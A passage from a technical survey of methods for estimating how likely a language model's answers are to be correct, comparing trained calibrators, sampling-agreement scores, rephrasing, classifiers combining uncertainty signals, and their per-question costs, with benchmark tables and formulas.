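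| Answers compared | Pinocchio's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answers to any questions from 20 benchmarks | 0.863 |
| Answers to questions from the same benchmark (mean) | 0.793 |
| Answers to the same question | 0.726 |

The last row covers a different set of answers from the other two, so comparisons between the rows are only approximate. They suggest that much of the 0.863 comes from recognising hard benchmarks and hard questions, but that Pinocchio's output also depends on the answer itself.

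Pinocchio also receives the name of the target model, so it might have scored well on the last test just by favouring the stronger models. To check this, Hayes and colleagues paired each answer with the other models' names. Pinocchio still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.705.

The name of the benchmark is another clue to a question's difficulty, but an ordinary user's question doesn't come with one. Without the names of the benchmark and the target model, AUROC over all questions fell from 0.863 to 0.813. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well Pinocchio would work on ordinary questions.

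It is less clear what a calibrator picks up from the answer. Hedging seems to matter little, since adding or removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed Pinocchio's AUROC by less than 0.02. Giving the calibrator more text doesn't always help. When Ulmer and colleagues added GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning to APRICOT's input, AUROC stayed at 0.72 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on CoQA. Pinocchio was also barely better than chance at finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.53.

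### A new model or a new kind of question

A calibrator like APRICOT learns to predict one target model's errors on one kind of question. Suppose the old model got 40% of tax law questions right and its successor gets 90% right. The calibrator would keep giving confidences of around 0.4 until someone collected the new model's answers, labelled them and retrained the calibrator.

Ulmer and colleagues warn that APRICOT may be unreliable when users' questions differ from the training questions. Their experiment could not measure how serious this problem is, because the training and test questions always came from the same dataset. They add that APRICOT's confidences could be less trustworthy for some groups of people, and that in safety-sensitive uses someone should check both the answers and the confidences.

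Xia and colleagues' Calib-n partly addresses the first problem. It trains one calibrator for a whole group of target models, either five large ones or seven small ones. The calibrator takes the question and every model's answer, and outputs a separate confidence for each answer, so it can use disagreement between the models as a sign that an answer may be wrong.

Calib-n still can't assess a model outside the group, and to get a confidence for one model's answer, a user has to collect answers from all the others. The benefit of pooling also varied. The table shows the ECE for Google's Gemma 2 27B on Natural Questions, with a prompt that contained only the question and one that added worked examples.

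| Calibrator | Question only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| Right-or-wrong targets, answers from one model | 0.064 | 0.146 |
| Right-or-wrong targets, answers from five models | 0.056 | 0.088 |

Pooling made a large difference with one prompt and hardly any with the other. Across all experiments, a calibrator that used focal loss and only one model's answers performed best most often.

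### Can a calibrator assess a model it has never seen?

Calibrators may also work for new target models. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) reported that a logistic model built for one language model transferred well to others on the same dataset. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has any information about its own errors that an outside calibrator lacks.

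Llama 3 70B was trained to predict which MMLU questions it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B was trained to make the same predictions about Llama. Neither model was given Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models were also given the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at spotting Llama's errors, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Llama therefore had no visible advantage in predicting its own errors.

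Xiao and colleagues then trained a single calibrator, Qwen3 8B, on answers from eight target models, with about 10,000 MMLU answers from each. The calibrator takes the question, the answer and the name of the target model, and predicts whether the answer is right. The probability it assigns to the token "yes" is the confidence estimate. This method needs token probabilities only from the calibrator, which users run themselves.

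They compared this general calibrator with specialised ones trained for each test. In the first two rows the target model was new to the general calibrator, and in the last row the dataset was new.

| What was new | AUROC: specialised | AUROC: general | ECE: specialised | ECE: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
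| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.023 | 0.105 |

For a new target model, the general calibrator did about as well as one trained specifically for that model, or better. It was trained on eight times as many labelled answers as each specialised calibrator, which may partly explain its success.

The new dataset was harder for the general calibrator, which ranked the TriviaQA answers as well as the specialised one did but gave confidences that were off by about ten percentage points on average. Recalibrating them on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

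Calibrators transfer well between models partly because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even without seeing any answers, the general calibrator predicted correctly about two percentage points more often than the specialised ones. Adding the chosen option to the input raised accuracy by about seven points for the general calibrator and four for the specialised ones. Xiao and colleagues think this is because the calibrator compares the option with its own knowledge of the subject, which works for any target model. Adding the full wording of the answer improved accuracy further.

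A calibrator that works like this is partly a second model judging the answer, so it shares the weakness described earlier for comparing two models and is likely to miss errors that it would make itself. An 8-billion-parameter calibrator may be able to judge many MMLU answers, especially since the benchmark is public and may have been in its training text. It will be much less able to judge answers to questions that are difficult for the strongest commercial models.

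### Transfer to the newest models

Hayes and colleagues tested transfer on harder questions and more recent models. They trained Pinocchio on about 32,000 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks, most of which are still hard for such models. Its mean AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models and 0.814 on answers from thirteen other models.

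The unseen models included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained. The AUROC on its answers was 0.804, based on 380 answers, with a standard error of about 0.02. A score based only on answer length reached 0.633. An AUROC of 0.804 is a strong result for a model that returns neither token probabilities nor its full reasoning, and it required only one answer per question.

Transfer depended heavily on which models supplied the training answers. The table shows the mean AUROC on eleven of the unseen models.

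| Source of the training answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four strong models | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5 mini | 0.778 |
| The same five, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 0.814 |

Many of the unseen models were older or weaker than the four strong ones, so they probably made kinds of mistakes that were missing from the first calibrator's training data. The additional models also supplied more training answers, which may explain part of the gain. A calibrator could also work poorly on a future model that makes new kinds of mistakes.

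An earlier experiment with three target models gives more reason for caution about the benefit of pooling. Calibrators trained on one model's answers had mean AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.76 on the other two models. A calibrator trained on all three scored 0.878, but it was tested on the same models whose answers it was trained on. When Hayes and colleagues trained on two models and tested on the third, the mean was 0.843. This is the fairer figure to compare with the single-model results, although these calibrators had about twice as much training data.

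Pinocchio's ranking transferred better than its probabilities, as with Xiao and colleagues' calibrator on TriviaQA. On four unseen open models, its AUROC was about 0.81, but its ECE was 0.26, no better than that of many stated confidences. With 100 labelled answers from the new model, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.08. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced it to 0.06.

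This pattern makes sense if the new model is simply more or less accurate than the ones in the training data. The same questions are still harder, but the confidences are all too high or all too low. A hundred labels are enough to estimate that shift, but not to train a calibrator to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. If the confidences rank answers to new questions poorly, Hayes and colleagues recommend further training instead of recalibration.

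Performance barely dropped on benchmarks left out of training. Hayes and colleagues repeated the training four times, leaving out five benchmarks each time, and the mean AUROC was 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. But all 20 benchmarks were academic tests or similar collections in English, with gradable answers. Users' questions may differ from these much more than the benchmarks differ from one another.

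### Learning from labelled examples in the prompt

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, took a different approach to transfer. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, does not use the text of the question or the answer. It works for classification tasks, where the target model chooses from a fixed list of labels, and it relies on labelled examples in the prompt.

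Suppose a prompt contains eight online comments, each labeled "toxic" or "harmless", followed by a new comment for the model to classify. The target model also predicts the label of each of the eight comments, using the examples before it, and CalibFormer compares these predictions with the known labels. If the model gave its predictions a probability of 0.95 but got only five of the eight right, 0.95 is probably too high for the new comment too.

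At each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the probability of the model's preferred label
- the probability of its second choice
- whether its previous prediction was right
- the probability it gave to the previous true label
- the squared error of that probability

A very small network with about 600,000 parameters uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the new prediction is right. None of the five numbers is specific to a particular model or subject, so the same network can work with any target model and any list of labels.

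Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three open models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of these tasks. CalibFormer reduced its average ECE from 0.122 to 0.045 when the examples in the prompt were chosen at random, and from 0.102 to 0.040 when they were similar to the new question. The best alternative, fitting a temperature to the same examples, gave an ECE of 0.067 with random examples and 0.066 with similar ones. CalibFormer sometimes made calibration slightly worse when the model was already well calibrated on a task.

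Adding text embeddings to CalibFormer's input raised its average ECE on unseen tasks from 0.054 to 0.085, apparently because the network memorised details of the training tasks. Mbacke and colleagues, whose experiments included GPT-4.1, saw no consistent gain from adding APRICOT-style question embeddings to their own classifiers.

The main obstacle for black-box users is that CalibFormer needs the probability of each label, which many of the newest commercial models don't return. When Dhar and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from 20 labels sampled from Phi-4-mini, a small open model, CalibFormer still worked well.

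With eight examples and one new question, this takes 180 responses. If every prompt uses the same examples in the same order, the first 160 can be reused and each further question takes 20. Choosing similar examples for each question gave better calibration for most models, but it changes the prompt every time, which rules out this saving.

Open-ended answers are a more basic limit, because they have no fixed list of labels to assign probabilities to, and a prompt with a few example answers doesn't provide a simple record of right and wrong predictions.

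## Classifiers trained on uncertainty scores and past results

Stated confidence and agreement among samples often fail on different questions. A model may give the same wrong answer ten times but rate it as doubtful when asked, or state 95% confidence in an answer that changes with every sample. The two signals combined can therefore rank answers better than either alone.

The simplest way to combine uncertainty scores is a weighted average. A small classifier trained on labelled answers is more flexible. It takes several scores as input and outputs the probability that an answer is right. It doesn't need the text of the question and answer, which APRICOT learns from.

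### BSDetector: fixed weights

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which needs only text and no labelled answers. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers the question at a temperature of 0. This is the answer to assess.
2. The model answers five more times at a temperature of 1, with an instruction to reason step by step.
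3. An entailment model compares each of the five with the original answer and estimates the probability that they do not contradict each other.
4. The model receives its original answer and says whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain. A second prompt asks whether it is really sure.

Let $s_i$ be the probability that sampled answer $i$ does not contradict the original, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. The agreement score $O$ and the final confidence $C$ are

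$$O = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(0.8\,s_i + 0.2\,r_i) \qquad\qquad C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S$$

$S$ is the average of the two self-assessments, where "correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Chen and Mueller used these three options because models nearly always gave a number above 90 when asked for one from 0 to 100.

Suppose the original answer is "Canberra", and the five samples are "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" and "Sydney". If the entailment model judges them all correctly and with certainty, $O$ is 0.76. If the language model then answers "correct" and "not sure", $S$ is 0.75 and the final confidence is also 0.76.

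If the model repeats an answer every time, the self-assessment can't lower its confidence below 0.7, even if the model twice calls the answer incorrect. That score may be low enough to rank the answer below others, but it is hardly a believable probability. Chen and Mueller measured only AUROC, so their results don't show whether BSDetector's confidences are calibrated.

The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agreement-only column leaves out the step-by-step instruction and exact matching as well as the self-assessment.

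| Dataset | Agreement only | Self-assessment only | BSDetector | BSDetector without step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

BSDetector did best on all four datasets, but much of its advantage on GSM8K came from the step-by-step instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original answers were right on only 47% of these maths problems. The samples probably did better because they included reasoning, so BSDetector was in effect checking quick answers against more careful ones. This difference would be smaller with a model that always reasons, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

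The fixed weights don't suit every task. When Chen and Mueller replaced their similarity measure with word overlap, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.857 on CommonsenseQA but fell from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA. Entailment models can be unreliable on one-word answers, which are common in multiple choice, so a weight of 0.8 on the entailment model's output was probably too high for CommonsenseQA.

### Rewording the question

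BSDetector changes the prompt to get more varied answers. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, relied on such changes alone. A model rewrites a multiple-choice question ten times, a separate copy of it answers each version, and the share of the most common answer is the confidence. They compared four instructions for rewriting:

- replace words with synonyms
- change the structure of the sentence
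- paraphrase the whole question freely
- expand the question with more detail

The expanded version of one question shows the risk. The original asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the expanded version added "through enzyme secretion". Two of the four options mention enzymes, but the right answer, saliva, does not. The added phrase could therefore push the model towards a wrong option, and the resulting disagreement would be weak evidence of uncertainty about the original question.

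Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why rewording can produce calibrated confidences. Suppose there are two options, and the model's log-odds for the first are $z$. Each rewording shifts the log-odds by a random amount, and the model picks the first option whenever the total is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale $s$, the model picks the first option with probability

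$$\sigma(z/s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/s}}$$

With a scale of 1, this is the probability that the model assigns to the option, which most of the newest commercial models don't return. With a scale of 2, it is that probability after temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Rewording could therefore partly replace the temperature setting that many providers have removed, but the user can't choose the scale directly because it depends on how strongly the rewordings affect the model.

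The experiments used three small open models and three sets of school science questions. The table compares sampling answers to the original question with expanding the question, for two of the models on one set, ARC-Challenge. For the expanded questions, the models always gave their most probable answer, so all the variation came from the wording.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
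| Mistral 7B | Sampling the original question | 0.746 | 0.272 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 7B | Expanding the question | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 13B | Sampling the original question | 0.462 | 0.125 | 0.753 |
| Llama 2 13B | Expanding the question | 0.441 | 0.154 | 0.784 |

Expanding the question greatly improved Mistral's calibration and ranking, but lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. It made little difference for Llama, whose sampled answers already varied. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning. A user could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the reworded versions only to estimate confidence in that answer.

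### Learning the weights from labelled answers

The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* keeps the weighted average but tunes its weights on labelled answers. Logistic regression goes a step further and turns the weighted sum into a probability. If $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the scores for an answer, the confidence is

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Kx_K)$$

This is Platt scaling with several scores instead of one. Training sets the weights and the constant $b$ to the values that make the labelled outcomes most probable.

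In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained such a classifier on scores from six tests:

- **Resampling:** ask the same question five times, with different ways of choosing the tokens.
- **Paraphrasing:** translate the prompt into French and back.
- **Reordering:** move sentences that contain names to random places in the prompt.
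- **Repetition:** repeat a sentence that contains a name.
- **Word removal:** delete common words such as "the" and "are", but keep negations.
- **Splitting:** divide a long answer in two and check whether the parts contradict each other.

The changes apply to the passage if the prompt includes one, and otherwise to the question. In one example, the passage says that Normandy is a region of France, and the question asks which country Normandy is in. The answer changes to Denmark after reordering and to Norway after words are removed, so the answer is sensitive to details that should not matter.

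Each of the first five tests produces five answers and two scores: the number of groups the answers form by meaning, and the average word overlap between them. Splitting adds one more score, for a total of at most eleven. Splitting can't have mattered much for question answering, because the prompts asked for answers of under five words.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Google's Flan-UL2 on TriviaQA, SQuAD, CoQA and Natural Questions. They trained each classifier on 1,000 labelled answers and tested it on the remaining thousands. The classifiers had a higher AUROC than every alternative in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4, their AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the best alternative, stated confidence averaged over five responses. The advantage was larger for the other models, such as Llama 2 on CoQA, where the classifier's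 AUROC was 0.92 and the best alternative's was 0.78.

ECE was between 0.01 and 0.06 on these datasets. Giving the alternatives as many responses as the classifier barely changed their results, so the classifier's advantage did not come simply from more sampling. Cutting the labelled answers from 1,000 to 250 lowered the classifier's AUROC by only 0.01 for Llama 2 on CoQA but by 0.07 for Flan-UL2 on Natural Questions.

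The classifier worked less well on summaries. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.77 for one older model that specialises in summarising news articles and 0.57 for another.

The way Pedapati and colleagues labelled answers may make their method look better than it is. They counted an answer as right if its ROUGE score against the reference was above 0.3, and they used the same kind of word overlap to calculate half of the classifier's uncertainty scores. Wording and length can affect both the labels and these scores, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict the labelling rule. When GPT-4 judged the summaries instead, AUROC was slightly higher, but the team did not repeat this check for question answering.

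### A new model or a new dataset

The most useful scores were similar for different models on the same dataset. Word overlap among resampled answers ranked first for all four models on TriviaQA and CoQA, and overlap after reordering ranked first for all four on SQuAD. Pedapati and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on one model's answers and applied them to another's. The table shows the AUROCs for GPT-4's answers.

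| Dataset | Trained on GPT-4 | Trained on Llama 2 | Trained on Flan-UL2 | Trained on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Natural Questions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A classifier trained on a small open model's answers ranked GPT-4's answers nearly as well as one trained on GPT-4's own. The largest drop was for Flan-UL2 on CoQA, where training the classifier on Llama 2's answers instead of Flan-UL2's own lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.79.

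This result covers only ranking, because the researchers did not report ECE for the transferred classifiers. For any model, answers with more agreement are usually more likely to be right, so even rough weights can rank them sensibly. The constant $b$ depends much more on the particular model's accuracy. Pinocchio's results, described earlier, show that ranking can carry over to new models even when the probabilities need recalibration.

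Transfer between models on one dataset also doesn't show that a classifier will work on a new dataset. Pedapati and colleagues did not test transfer between datasets, which they expect to be harder. A classifier trained on SQuAD, for example, relies on how a model's answers change when the sentences of a passage are reordered. TriviaQA questions come without a passage, and most are a single sentence, so there is nothing to reorder. The same score would then measure little more than the variation from ordinary resampling, and the weight the classifier learned for it would no longer be appropriate.

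In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested how well classifiers trained on one dataset work on a related one. They trained the classifiers on various uncertainty scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The datasets came in pairs, such as two sets of maths problems, or paragraphs about rivers paired with paragraphs about edible mushrooms. Training on one dataset in a pair and testing on the other lowered AUROC by at most 0.03, compared with training on the test dataset itself. The transferred classifier still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases.

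One pair, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, differed greatly in difficulty, with Gemini 2.5 Flash getting 93% of the questions right on HotpotQA and 31% on SimpleQA. A classifier could rank answers well on both and still be far too confident on SimpleQA. Chauhan and colleagues report only AUROC for these transfers, so the size of this problem is unknown. They did not test transfer between subjects, such as from maths to trivia, or between target models.

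Chauhan and colleagues also tested how much a user loses without token probabilities. On five datasets of short answers, classifiers that used only text beat the best single text-based score in 19 of 20 cases, by an average of 0.028 in AUROC. Classifiers that also used token probabilities scored about 0.03 higher still on average, and 0.12 higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of maths problems (0.902 against 0.785). In many cases the difference was small enough to fit the researchers' description of the text-only classifiers as nearly as effective.

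Logistic regression often reached its best performance with 100 to 200 labelled responses. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, needed 300 to 500 but were sometimes more accurate. With the full training data, the best classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) never exceeded 0.06 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

### Adding the model's record on similar questions

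Mbacke and colleagues trained a classifier on uncertainty scores and the target model's past results. They point out that anyone who plans to use an uncertainty score needs labelled answers to evaluate it, and that the same answers can train a classifier.

The target models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The test set had 8,000 multiple-choice questions each from CommonsenseQA and SciQ, 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and all 4,326 from SimpleQA. Each model answered every question 21 times. The first answer, at a temperature of 0, was the one assessed. The other 20, at a temperature of 1, were used to compute the semantic scores, which were semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and two scores based on graded similarity.

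The labelled questions formed two sets, one for training the classifier and one for reference. For each new question, the method finds the 20 reference questions with the most similar embeddings and looks up whether the target model answered them correctly. The classifier receives:

- the stated confidence and the semantic scores
- the 20 right-or-wrong labels, with their mean and standard deviation
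- the 20 similarities to the new question, with their mean and standard deviation

For example, if the model got 13 of the 20 similar questions right, the mean label is 0.65. The similarities indicate how relevant those results are to the new question.

Mbacke and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest, applied temperature scaling to the results, and reported whichever classifier did better. They also trained a version without the semantic scores, so it needs only one answer and its stated confidence. The first table compares how well the methods ranked answers, averaged over five runs. The semantic column shows the best of the semantic scores.

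| AUROC | Stated confidence | Semantic score | APRICOT | Classifier, one answer | Classifier, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.494 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.452 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.457 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.489 | 0.667 | 0.782 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | | | | | |
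| CommonsenseQA | 0.697 | 0.648 | 0.498 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.456 | 0.858 | 0.874 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.721 | 0.762 |
| SimpleQA | 0.640 | 0.790 | 0.412 | 0.649 | 0.786 |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.508 | 0.638 | 0.710 |
| SciQ | 0.769 | 0.719 | 0.543 | 0.778 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.496 | 0.753 | 0.790 |
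| SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.725 | 0.490 | 0.662 | 0.755 |

The second table gives the calibration errors. It adds temperature-scaled stated confidence, which has the same AUROC as the original, and leaves out the semantic scores because they are not probabilities.

| ECE | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, temperature-scaled | APRICOT | Classifier, one answer | Classifier, 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
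| **GPT-4.1** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.660 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| SciQ | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.966 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Natural Questions | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| SimpleQA | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.312 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.584 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| SciQ | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.959 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Natural Questions | 0.330 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
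| SimpleQA | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.766 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | | | | | |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.106 | 0.027 | 0.462 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| SciQ | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.915 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Natural Questions | 0.304 | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.114 | 0.032 |
| SimpleQA | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.943 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

The classifier with 21 answers had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 cases and was practically tied for first in the other. On average it beat the better of stated confidence and the best semantic score by 0.03, about the same as the gain of Chauhan and colleagues' text-only classifiers over the best single score. The AUROCs may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the better of the two classifiers separately in each run. The results in their appendix suggest that this added less than 0.01 for the GPT-4.1 models.

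The results were similar for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, on three of the datasets. The classifier's AUROC was 0.796 on Natural Questions, 0.857 on SciQ and 0.787 on SimpleQA, and its ECE was below 0.03 on all three.

### One fitted number often repairs stated confidence

Temperature scaling fits only one number, but the scaled confidence had an ECE below 0.03 in 7 of the 12 cases. With GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, for example, scaling reduced the ECE from 0.322 to 0.016. In five of the 12 cases, the scaled confidence was better calibrated than the classifier with 21 answers. A user who needs calibrated probabilities and can accept how the confidence scores rank the answers may therefore need nothing more complicated.

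The classifier was more reliably calibrated, however. Its highest ECE was 0.040, while the scaled confidence reached 0.183 on SimpleQA, probably because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across 0.5. Platt scaling of the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap because it does not have this limit, but Mbacke and colleagues did not test it.

### Which score works depends on the task

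Stated confidence ranked answers better than the semantic scores on both multiple-choice datasets, except for GPT-4.1 nano on CommonsenseQA. On SimpleQA, the semantic scores were better for all three models, by 0.08 to 0.15. On Natural Questions, the two were close.

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model that doesn't know the answer may invent a different name or date each time. Multiple choice gives it only four or five options, so it is more likely to repeat the same wrong one. The results for CommonsenseQA suggest that this problem grows with model size. From GPT-4.1 nano to the full GPT-4.1, the AUROC of the best semantic score fell from 0.693 to 0.645, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.626 to 0.743. The difficulty of comparing very short answers, as in BSDetector's results on the same dataset, may also have contributed.

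The classifier's main practical advantage is that the user doesn't have to know in advance which score will work. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence alone had an AUROC 0.15 lower than the classifier's on SimpleQA, and the best semantic score alone had an AUROC 0.26 lower on SciQ.

### How much the past results add

In the cheaper version of the classifier, adding the record on similar questions to stated confidence raised AUROC by only about 0.015 on average, and did not raise it at all for GPT-4.1 on SciQ. A record of 20 questions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model gets 60% of similar questions right, the share in a sample of 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The record also contains no information about the particular answer, a limitation it shares with a calibrator that sees only the question.

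The classifier with 21 answers performed better mainly because it included the semantic scores. Mbacke and colleagues did not test a version that combined those scores with stated confidence but left out the past results, so it is unclear how much the past results contributed to the full version.

A more capable model may make better use of similar questions. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B five similar past questions, along with the target model's answers and whether each was right, then asked it how likely a new answer was to be right. For MMLU answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the examples raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3 8B did not benefit. This approach needs no training, but the prompts are several times as long, and the confidences were still worse calibrated than those of a trained calibrator.

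### Why APRICOT did so badly

Mbacke and colleagues ran APRICOT with the default settings in its published code. APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, so it ranked answers about as well as chance. They acknowledge that tuning it for each task would probably have improved it, but consider the comparison fair because their own method involves no tuning. But their procedure automatically chooses settings for each task, such as the number and depth of the decision trees.

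APRICOT's calibration errors suggest a failed training run rather than a limit of the method. For GPT-4.1 on SciQ, its ECE was 0.966. GPT-4.1 is nearly always right on SciQ, so APRICOT must have given these answers a confidence near zero. Even a calibrator that had learned nothing from the text could have predicted the average of its training targets. That average would have been close to 1, giving an ECE close to 0.

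For GPT-4.1 nano on SimpleQA, the ECE was almost as large, at 0.943, but the error was probably in the opposite direction. SimpleQA is very hard for small models. GPT-4o mini answered only 8% of the questions correctly in tests by Chauhan and colleagues. If nano was also nearly always wrong, APRICOT must have assigned nano's wrong answers a confidence near 1.

Reversed labels, with right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right, would explain both errors. If a model is right with frequency $a$ and the calibrator gives every answer a confidence of $1-a$, then

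$$\mathrm{ECE} = |2a - 1|$$

The reported errors would then imply that GPT-4.1 got 98% of SciQ and 83% of CommonsenseQA right, and that nano got 3% of SimpleQA and 39% of Natural Questions right, all of which are plausible. The 39% figure also fits the temperature scaling result. If most of nano's stated confidences were above 0.5, scaling could not bring their average below 0.5, so at an accuracy of 39% the ECE would be at least 0.11. The reported value is 0.129.

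Reversed labels alone can't explain APRICOT's results. If its calibrator had learned from them which questions were hard, it would have ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC well below 0.5. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, so it seems to have learned the average of the reversed labels and little else. The evidence for reversed labels is indirect, and another training fault could have produced a similar pattern.

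Other researchers got much better results from APRICOT. It had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83 in the original experiment, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that includes that work, reports that adding the target model's own assessment of its uncertainty to the input improved results further. On SciQ, Xia and colleagues measured ECEs of roughly 0.09 to 0.16 and AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72 with small target models. These results are modest, but the ECEs are far below 0.966. A fair comparison between APRICOT and the new classifier on GPT-4.1 would require training APRICOT successfully.

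## What the methods cost and what they depend on

Stated confidence adds a few tokens to an answer the user is already paying for. Sampling adds whole answers, and a trained calibrator moves most of the cost to before the first question. One formula covers all three:

$$\text{cost per question} = K\,(n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + A + \frac{F}{N}$$

$K$ is the number of extra calls to the target model. Each call uses $n_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $n_{\text{out}}$ output tokens, including any hidden reasoning, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$. $A$ is the cost of running auxiliary models. $F$ is the one-off cost of labelling answers and training a calibrator. $N$ is the number of questions the calibrator assesses before a new model or topic makes it outdated.

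$K$ is 0 for APRICOT and for a confidence stated along with the answer. It is 7 for BSDetector, usually 10 for semantic entropy, and 25 for the classifier that Pedapati and colleagues trained on altered prompts.

### Two priced questions

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each have a list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 4 Carbon has cost half as much, $4 and $20, since a promotion ended on 1 December, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Google charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate, and the examples below assume that OpenAI and Anthropic do too.

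At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one response to a short factual question costs $0.0048 if it uses 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens, including a little reasoning. A response to a hard problem with 500 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, costs $0.324, about 68 times as much. The table shows how much extra samples add to the cost of 1,000 questions. Batch prices are half the standard prices.

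| Extra samples | Short question | Short question, batch | Hard problem | Hard problem, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.80 | $2.40 | $324 | $162 |
| 5 | $24 | $12 | $1,620 | $810 |
| 10 | $48 | $24 | $3,240 | $1,620 |
| 20 | $96 | $48 | $6,480 | $3,240 |

Ten extra samples multiply either bill by eleven. The cost of a thousand short questions rises from about $5 to $53, which few users would notice, while the cost of a thousand hard problems rises from $324 to $3,564.

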